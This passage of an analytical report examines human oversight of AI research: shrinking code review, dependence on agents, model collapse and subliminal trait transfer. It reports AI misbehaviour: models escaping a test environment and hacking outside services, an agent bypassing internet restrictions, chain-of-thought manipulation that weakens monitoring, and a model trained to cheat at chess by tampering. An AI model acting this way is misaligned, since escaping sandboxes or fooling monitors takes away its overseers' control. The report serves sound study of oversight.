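Deference explains why one person accepts a wrong result, but a whole laboratory can fall behind on checking when its oversight gap widens. This gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets, which Chan and colleagues call oversight demand and achieved oversight. They also define oversight capacity as how much oversight the organisation could provide, given its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Spare capacity doesn't close the gap unless the organisation uses it.

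For example, agents might produce 100 changes a week that someone ought to read closely. The team has enough skilled people to read 70, but with a deadline coming it reads 40, leaving a gap of 60. If the company hires another reviewer but then asks her to work on the next model, capacity goes up and the gap stays the same.

AI can move all three quantities in either direction. The table arranges the possibilities that Chan and colleagues list.

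| | How AI could narrow the gap | How AI could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Better models may make fewer errors than people | Agents produce more work to review, may make more errors than people, and may raise the stakes of each decision |
| Capacity | Researchers have more time, agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor agents continuously in ways that people would not accept | Results become harder to follow, companies employ fewer researchers, and those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code |
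| Achieved oversight | AI tools make checking cheaper, so companies may do more of it | People delegate without supervising, or make careless decisions because everything moves faster |

Several of the hopeful entries depend on something else going well. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may spend the hours they save on making models more capable, which adds to the demand for checking. Fewer errors per change won't reduce that demand if the number of changes grows faster than the error rate falls. If 100 changes with a 5 per cent error rate become 400 with a 2 per cent error rate, reviewers have eight bad changes to find instead of five, and there are 49 good changes for every bad one instead of 19.

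The value of logs has also become less certain since Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026. An agent's log includes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, which companies read for signs of misbehaviour. In September, Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Advanced models can manipulate their chain of thought and can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing one. A log of the commands an agent ran would still show what it did, but a reviewer would have to work out why.

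### What has happened to code review

Programmers usually submit code as separate changes, called pull requests, and a colleague reviews each one before it joins the shared code. None of the large AI companies publishes figures on how carefully its staff review code, so the best evidence comes from AI projects whose code is public.

Bodkin and colleagues collected data on 2,135 such projects belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They looked for traces of AI tools, such as the signature a coding agent adds to its work. By the end they found traces in 17 per cent of changes, which is a minimum estimate of AI use because many tools leave none.

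Among 337 people who contributed regularly throughout, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183 per cent, from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines a quarter. For those with detected AI use, it rose by 202 per cent.

People still reviewed most AI-written changes. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed stayed near 80 per cent where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI, and was typically about eight percentage points lower where they did. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few projects with many AI-written changes and little review may account for it. The gap therefore doesn't show that reviewers generally skip AI-written code.

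The clearest decline was in review comments. In early 2024, people wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46 per cent of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36 per cent for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

However, a rate per thousand lines also falls when changes get longer, as they did here. The last two rows of this table are calculated from Bodkin and colleagues' published monthly totals.

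| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each AI-written change, a much smaller drop than in the headline figures. Which number matters more depends on what the extra lines contain. If they are ordinary code, reviewers have about twice as much to read in each change and say less about it. If many come from automatically generated files, which the count includes, there may be little in them to discuss.

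Fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers understand less. A reviewer has less to say about a clean change, and she may have put her questions to the agent rather than to a colleague. The number of comments also fell for changes with no detected AI use, although undetected AI use could explain part of that decline.

Human review has declined most among what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about a fifth in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 5 to 15 per cent. In projects that were active throughout, the share of changes reviewed fell much less, to about 44 per cent in June. Bodkin and colleagues chose the 42 accounts by volume alone and didn't establish whether AI wrote their code.

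### A company that ran out of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a medium-sized business software company to study what reviewers do when the volume of changes rises. It follows 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged. Ten months later they had nearly reached the target, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

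The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The next table converts the percentages into numbers of changes, starting from 100, to make it clearer how much work the reviewers were still doing. The numbers are approximate because the starting dates of the figures may differ slightly.

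| What a person did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so each person commented on about the same number. Hao He and colleagues measured this directly and found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, and to have approved other changes without comment or left them to the software. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

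Yet the code didn't get noticeably worse. The company merged about the same share of changes as before, and the share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

This is the best evidence that a company can read less of its code without immediate harm. Hao He and colleagues treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and list its limitations. Merge rates mean less once reviewers become more lenient. The share of reverts can fall because there are more changes of every kind. Developers may have used AI for safer work, and none of the measures would detect code that becomes hard to maintain a year later. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier study of three open-source projects in which participation in reviews predicted the number of defects after release.

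Another reason not to apply the result to AI research is that mistakes there can be harder to notice and undo. This company sells customer support software to other businesses. If a change breaks the product, a customer may complain within hours and an engineer can undo it. If a model trains on too little Welsh, nobody complains during training, and the developer may find out only after the run, when undoing the change no longer repairs the model.

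### What laboratory staff say

The evidence from inside the AI companies is mostly testimony, with little measurement. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, almost five of them at the company, according to his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. He included himself, saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

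He added that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". If a researcher asks an agent to run an experiment, draw the charts and explain them, she sees the result only through the agent, so she could read everything it wrote and still not have checked the result.

Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, described using one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what another copy had produced. He said there was really no choice, and that the change was recent, since "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". If he is right, the practice changed within about a year, because new models come out every few months.

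These remarks deserve some weight because the speakers know the work and have little to gain by saying they don't read it. But they describe only a few people's habits and impressions. Selsam was also making a case, mainly that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests reveal less about how they would behave otherwise. People alarmed about AI are more likely to publish statements like his than colleagues who read their code every day.

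Public descriptions of company practice don't settle whether people still check AI output carefully. Bodkin and colleagues quote Google's statement that its engineers approve the new code that AI generates, but approval could mean a careful review or a click without comment. They also examine Boris Cherny's account of how Anthropic and other companies adopt AI, in which automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive provide much of the protection. They find no step at which anyone verifies that people understand the result.

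All these people describe the volume of work to check more than its difficulty. AI safety researchers have long expected that models would one day produce work too advanced for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of work could overwhelm human oversight long before then. An expert who can understand any single change may still be unable to read them all.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

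Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the supervisor's abilities. Their argument concerns both lost skill and lapses of attention, which can happen in an afternoon.

A person who works with an AI agent wants to finish her own task, but she must also judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe and correct. To judge well, she has to remember the plan, follow what the agent has done and anticipate what its next step might break. The agent repeatedly interrupts her to ask for permission. Most requests are harmless, so she starts approving them without much thought, which researchers call approval fatigue. She may then approve a harmful request because it looks like the others.

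Developers who no longer write the code become less familiar with it, which makes checking it harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which such developers struggled to find and fix even simple problems. The researchers also worry about what would happen if companies used approvals as a sign of quality in training. Tired reviewers tend to approve whatever reads smoothly, so the model would learn to write smooth, oversimplified summaries.

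Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often while a long plan is already under way. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to settle into good habits. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation, and a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust.

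Oversight could plausibly wear down in this way, but the company that Hao He and colleagues studied offers some evidence that reviewers had not grown careless about AI's work in particular. After the target was announced, AI-written changes attracted about 9 per cent more comments from people than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for length. They also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, although some of that may be time spent waiting.

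These reviewers became less thorough overall as the number of changes grew, so AI authorship doesn't seem to be why they let AI's work through with little checking. Fatigue may have contributed, since a heavy load tires reviewers. Either way, the pattern suggests that sending each person fewer changes would help more than warning them to be suspicious of AI.

### Letting AI do the reading

Companies have mostly responded to the shortage of human reviewers by adding automated review. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That would have been a real improvement, since those bugs had got past whatever checks were in place at the time.

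The finding supports adding an automated reviewer more than it supports removing the human one, since about two-thirds of the bugs behind the incidents would have escaped the automated reviewer too. Suppose people catch 60 of every 100 bugs and an automated reviewer catches a third of the 40 they miss. Together they catch about 73. Before a company stops asking people to review code, it also needs to know how many of the 60 the automated reviewer would have caught alone. A study of past incidents can't measure that, because the bugs people caught never caused an incident.

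Scientific peer review allows a closer comparison between human and AI readers, though they are reading papers instead of code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 82 per cent of the time. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms.

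Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two people. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but a panel made up only of AI reviewers had much less variety. When a laboratory has one copy of a model check another's code, the second copy adds less than a second person would, because it is more likely to miss the same things.

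Researchers also saw AI reviews as an addition to human ones when AAAI, a leading AI conference, tried them at a large scale for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and reviewers in which about 54 per cent found the AI reviews useful and 20 per cent didn't. But 49 per cent thought the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, while 14 per cent disagreed. These are opinions, and authors may judge a review partly by how favourable it is to their paper.

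Bodkin and colleagues reject automated review as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. This standard is demanding, since nobody has shown that human review is adequate either, and an approval without comment provides very little assurance. For a routine change that would otherwise go unread, an AI reviewer is clearly better than nothing. The case for AI review is much weaker for changes to training data or monitoring software, where an undetected fault could affect the next model and the tools that check it.

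Code review spreads knowledge as well as catching defects, as Hao He and colleagues note. A person who reads a colleague's change learns how that part of the system works and can repair it later. If an AI reviews the change instead, it may catch the same bug, but nobody on the team learns how the code works.

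## Could AI developers still work without their AI?

A team can go for months without noticing that nobody knows how its code works, because the agents that wrote the code also repair it. The team would find out if it lost the agents, so one way to test for dependence is to withdraw the AI and see whether people can still do acceptable work.

### The withdrawal test

If developers lose their AI, their work may slow down, get worse or stop. Slower work counts as dependence only if the delay makes it unacceptable. How long they take to get back to acceptable work on their own also matters. A laboratory that can adjust in a week is much better off than one that has to spend three years hiring and training people.

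Whether AI developers could still work depends on how much AI they lose. A company that loses its newest model can go back to the previous one, which was its best tool a few months earlier. Losing all AI, from every supplier, would be far harder to work around.

An engineer whose agent repairs crashed training runs may need a few weeks of practice to regain the skill. A newcomer who never learned it would need longer.

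A team can pass the test even if some of its members fail, as long as one colleague can do the repair and has the time. A team whose members all pass can still fail if there is too much work, as with the engineers who could all fix crashes by hand but couldn't fix four crashes a week. How fast a team recovers depends partly on how much of its code agents wrote, because somebody has to read that code before anyone can fix it.

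A whole laboratory also has work that no number of people could do by hand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its strongest models in training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If OpenAI switched off all its AI, it would have no agents of its own to monitor, but it would still face outside attackers who use AI. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models".

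### Programmers who didn't want to take the test

METR came close to running a withdrawal test on individual programmers. Its first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. For a second trial, which began in August 2025, it recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

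This time many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. In its February account of what went wrong, METR (2026) reports a "significant increase" in people who chose not to take part, though it gives no count. Among the developers who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

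This spoiled the measurement. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI saves her nothing on seven of them and eight hours on each of the other three, so it cuts her total time by 24 per cent. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, AI will appear to save her no time.

In the raw results, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger. It also found that developers who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably say how long a task had taken them.

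Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Both were describing work that is slower without AI but still possible. Lower pay also played a part in the refusals, since METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour.

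The trial shows that dependence is hard to measure, because the people who would lose most without AI are the least willing to give it up. As dependence grows, the test becomes more important but harder to run. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and a design in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That design would be closer to actually losing AI, but METR expects it to deter even more developers. An AI company could avoid much of this difficulty by asking its own staff to take part during working hours.

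### When access really disappeared

Two AI companies lost or gave up access to some of their best models in 2026. None of these episodes was meant to test how much the companies depended on AI, and some AI remained available in every case.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality on the spot. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement that day, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after a suspension that *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts at 19 days.

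This is weak evidence about dependence. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to forget a skill or reorganise a team, and Anthropic's other models still worked. Anthropic thanked users for putting up with the disruption but didn't describe what they or its staff did in the meantime. Some work on safeguards clearly continued, because the company trained a new program to block the technique that had alarmed the government. Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, now answers requests that Fable 5's safeguards block.

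Customers wanted the new model. A week after the model returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it through credits. Android Authority (2026) reports that users objected and the company gave existing subscribers until 12 July. These objections don't show that users needed the model, since people also complain about losing things they could manage without.

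OpenAI's pauses came closer to withdrawing AI from a laboratory. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then examined the remaining jobs one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release.

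OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It blamed the engineering work and didn't mention staff struggling without AI. Smaller training runs and evaluations also continued. The delays therefore aren't evidence that OpenAI's researchers had become dependent on AI.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for more gaps. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to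 a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI still used AI during those 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found flaws that people had missed, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. People might have found them too, given more time, but the company used agents to solve a problem that an agent had caused. This is some evidence that OpenAI relies on AI for security work, but not that it couldn't do the work without AI.

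The published accounts don't cover how much other work OpenAI's staff got done. The company already tracks how many hours its agents run and how many researchers come to office hours for help, so it could find out by comparing both with the weeks before and after. It would be a good sign if researchers went back to asking colleagues for help and the colleagues could still answer.

Even with such figures, a short outage would be an easy test. Suppose a team works four times as fast with AI as without it. Two weeks without AI would then set its project back by a week and a half. If an outage only slows work that can wait, it can't delay a project by more than its own length plus the time it takes to restart. It does more damage if something can't wait, such as a huge training run that is going wrong or an attack on the company's computers. If the outage has no end date, the team has to redo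 its plans for the year.

### How an organisation comes to need AI

A company can become dependent on its AI without deciding to, for example when agents add code faster than anyone learns it. Suppose a programmer's output grows from 6,300 to 17,700 lines a quarter, as the median contributor's did in Bodkin and colleagues' study, but she can still learn only 6,300 new lines a quarter. She then falls 11,400 lines behind every quarter, or 45,600 in a year. If the agents disappeared after that year, she would need more than seven quarters to catch up, even if nobody added any more code.

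The real delay would probably be shorter, because reading is usually quicker than writing and she wouldn't need to know all of the code. But the example shows why a team may take a long time to recover if its programmers have lost their knowledge of a particular system, even when their general skills are as good as ever.

Plans also make a team dependent on its AI. When agents let five people run 40 experiments a quarter, their manager promises 40 for the next quarter, and other teams schedule their work around the results. The company may leave a vacancy unfilled because the team is keeping up. Each decision is reasonable while the AI works, but together they remove the slack that would have let the team manage without it. Getting that slack back means breaking promises or finding more people.

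Those people may be harder to find if companies hire fewer beginners. The August 2026 update to the "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found no widespread displacement of workers. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

Economists dispute how much of this gap AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The figure also isn't specific to AI laboratories, which may be growing fast enough to hire beginners anyway.

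If AI is part of the reason, the effect on dependence will be delayed. A company that stops hiring juniors this year still has its experienced engineers, so it would do no worse on a withdrawal test next month, but much worse once those engineers left. Hiring from rivals wouldn't work if they had stopped training juniors too. Salatino and colleagues, in their deliberately exaggerated account of the risks, predict the same for peer review, where researchers who lose the skill will have "no choice but to rely on AI-generated reviews".

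### Why compilers did so little harm

Programmers went through a similar change when they came to rely on compilers. A compiler translates a program from a language people can read easily into the basic instructions a processor carries out. Early programmers wrote those instructions themselves, and when IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, many doubted that it could match their work. Few programmers today could write a large program without a compiler. By the withdrawal test, they depend on compilers almost completely, since most software development would stop without them.

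In chip design, too, each generation of tools helps build the next. In the early 1970s engineers drew the layout of a processor by hand. A modern processor can have tens of billions of transistors, too many for anyone to lay out by hand however much time they had, so software decides where to put them and how to connect them. That software runs on computers whose chips engineers designed with earlier versions of it.

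These two kinds of dependence have done little harm, for reasons that apply only partly to AI agents.

| | Compilers | Chip-design software | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rules | A program written to a language standard means the same thing next year | The factory's rules for a valid layout are written down and hold for a whole generation of chips | The same request can produce different work each time, and a new model arrives every few months |
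| Testable output | Programmers run the program and see whether it behaves as it should | Separate software checks that the layout matches the intended circuit | Code with a good test or score is easy to check, but a choice of research direction isn't |
| Several suppliers | Many, including free compilers that anyone can copy and keep | Three large companies | Several companies, plus models that anyone can download |

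A compiler's rules are stable, so an expert who finds that it mistranslates an instruction can fix the error and expect it to stay fixed. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare but can still cause subtle problems. An AI agent, by contrast, has no written standard for handling a request such as "find out why the network is slow". A company can keep using an old model to avoid surprises, but then it gives up the improvements in the new one.

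Agents are most like compilers when their output is easy to test. If an agent makes a program run faster and the results stay the same, the engineer may not need to know how it did so. Tests don't catch everything, even with compilers. In 1984 the American computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that hidden sabotage could pass from one compiler to the next. But ordinary compiler mistakes usually show up quickly, whereas there is no such test for an agent's research judgements.

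Having several suppliers protects a customer against the failure of any one of them. During the Fable 5 suspension, a business could switch to an older Claude model or to another company. Multiple suppliers help less when the same cause affects them all. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and the order covered all three large suppliers until July. The Fable 5 order applied to one company, but Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the security finding that had prompted it. If the government had restricted every model that could do this, customers would have had far fewer alternatives.

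Unlike its customers, an AI laboratory owns its main tool, so no supplier can take it away. But the laboratory may have to stop using the tool because of what it does, as OpenAI did twice in three months. Software companies almost never have to shut down a compiler for trying to get around their security. Dependence therefore matters more with AI agents, because people may need to work without the agents when they have most reason to distrust them.

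### Competitors who keep going

A laboratory whose staff kept their skills and understood their code could still fall behind its rivals if it stopped using AI. If AI really made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, a laboratory that gave it up for good would need a year to produce what a similar rival produced in three months. With a smaller gain, it would fall behind more slowly.

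Whether work without AI is acceptable therefore depends partly on what competitors do. A good laboratory's output from 2023 would look like failure in 2026, even though the people might be just as able. If all the leading laboratories stopped using their strongest agents at the same time, each would slow down, but none would lose its place as a result, and their staff could again do acceptable work.

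*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to his staff in September about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. Each company would have to trust the others to stop, and agents running inside a rival's data centre are difficult to see from outside.

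OpenAI paused on its own in September. When companies release new models every few months, an 11-day pause shortens a company's lead only slightly, if at all. A company that needed six months to understand why its agents were misbehaving could fall a whole generation behind its rivals, which would give it a strong reason to decide after two weeks that it understood enough.

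## Can flaws pass from one AI generation to the next?

A company that restarts its agents before it understands why they misbehaved will probably use them to build its next model. Whatever was wrong with them could reach that model through the data, grades or code they produce. It could also reach the model through the people who work with the agents, because training uses human judgements too.

### Rare cases that vanish from the data

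*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which models degrade as each generation learns from the output of the one before. At first the models lose rare cases. Later their output becomes much less varied and stops resembling the original data.

Suppose a company has 100 worked maths problems, one of which uses an unusual method. A model learns the collection perfectly, so each new problem it writes has a 1 per cent chance of using that method. It writes 100 problems, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the method is missing from the next model's training data, and that model can't pass it on. As the process repeats, the chance that the method has disappeared rises to about 53 per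 cent after two rounds, 73 per cent after five and 84 per cent after ten.

Nothing in this example works against the unusual method. In some runs luck makes it more common, and it even has a 1 per cent chance of eventually becoming the only method in the collection. But a method that survives can still vanish later, and once it vanishes it doesn't return. Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds further errors.

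Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later models did 20 to 28 points worse. When they kept a random 10 per cent of it in every round, the loss was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

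Few developers would throw away all their real data after each model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared adding each round's new data to the old data with replacing the old data entirely. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When new data replaced the old, each generation predicted the original stories less well, but when data accumulated, later generations did as well as the first or better. In a similar test on pictures of faces, error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

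A simplified calculation shows why accumulating data helps. Suppose each new batch of synthetic data contains one unit of random error. If each batch replaces the old data, the next model takes on all of that error, and after ten generations the squared error is ten units. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so it moves the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth of a unit of squared error. The total squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

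Other researchers dispute that this solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays below a fixed limit. A model can meet that standard and still be worse than one trained only on real data, a result that *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) attributes to earlier work on accumulation.

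More recent work mostly supports keeping real data in training. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that models' vocabulary fell from 3,611 words to 62 when the training mix included no real clinical notes. Larger shares of real notes kept performance much steadier. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala and Namburi (2026) found no loss of accuracy from synthetic contamination in a small test, though their synthetic text didn't come from repeated rounds of training.

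Full collapse is unlikely as long as AI developers keep their human-written text and discard synthetic examples that fail a check. Losing rare cases is a more realistic worry. If a model can no longer use one unusual method, its average score over thousands of test questions hardly changes.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers can look for missing cases, but subliminal learning is harder to catch because a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and describe the steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

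The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else. Then they train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists without telling it anything about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is often much more likely to name cats than it was before the training.

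In the original study, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The usual explanation is that a model uses many of the same parameters to choose numbers and to choose animals. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, adjusting them to copy the teacher's numbers also shifts it toward the teacher's preferred animal. A different model would match the numbers through different adjustments. Most of the effect comes from a few places in the lists. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), it largely disappears if training skips the places where teachers with different traits would have produced different numbers.

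Saying "owl" more often is harmless, and a student may do it without preferring owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to the ones that worry safety researchers. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They also adjusted a teacher so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model.

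In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. But text alone was enough to pass on a skill. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary questions, and training the student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27 to 60 per cent.

Sharing a base model now seems to make it much easier for a teacher model to pass traits to a student, but it doesn't seem strictly required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small teacher and student models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no planted preference.

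| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

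The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but not when they retrained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did transfer a trait while retraining a whole model, though a much smaller one, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the wording around the task. One student named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same instructions as its training, and in 13 per cent when the instructions were missing, compared with 9 per cent before training.

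The riskiest arrangement is for a model to write training data for another version built on the same base. A successor that starts from scratch is much less likely to inherit a trait this way. The experiments used traits that researchers had planted, so they don't show how often an accidental flaw would pass to the next model.

### Grades that repeat the grader's mistakes

An older model can also pass on a flaw by grading the new model's answers, even if it writes none of the training data, because training rewards the answers it marks as right. Suppose the older model wrongly treats a certain statistical test as valid for small samples. The new model answers a question about this 100 times, giving the right answer 70 times and making the older model's mistake 30 times. The older model marks the 70 correct answers as wrong and the 30 mistaken ones as right, so training makes the mistake more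 common.

Random grading errors do less harm than shared ones because they partly cancel out. A grader may also favour writing that resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied models that scored their own summaries and those written by others. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them over ones that people considered equally good.

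In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Claude judged next steps suggested by researchers and by Claude models. The models usually lost when the researcher had chosen well, which rules out blanket favouritism. But the judge and the models could still share a blind spot, and a bad idea that appealed to both would win. Detecting this would take a judge with different weaknesses, or someone to carry out the suggestions and check the results.

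### What reading the code can't reveal

Code should be the safest route from one generation to the next because engineers can read it, but reading source code doesn't always reveal sabotage. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes. The first added a secret way in when the compiler translated the program that checks passwords. The second inserted both changes into the new compiler when the old one translated a clean copy of its own source code. A programmer could read every line of that source, find nothing wrong, and still produce a sabotaged compiler from it.

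An accidental bug is unlikely to be that elaborate, but Thompson's point applies to AI training in a simpler way. A program that has the current model write 10,000 examples and then trains the new model on them can be free of bugs and still pass on the current model's flaws, because those flaws are in the model's parameters, not in the code. The students that answered women in French learned that rule through such a process, and reviewing the training code would not have revealed it.

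### People who pick up the AI's bias

Developers often use people as an independent check on data and grades, but people who use AI all day may not stay independent of it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI system and back to other people.

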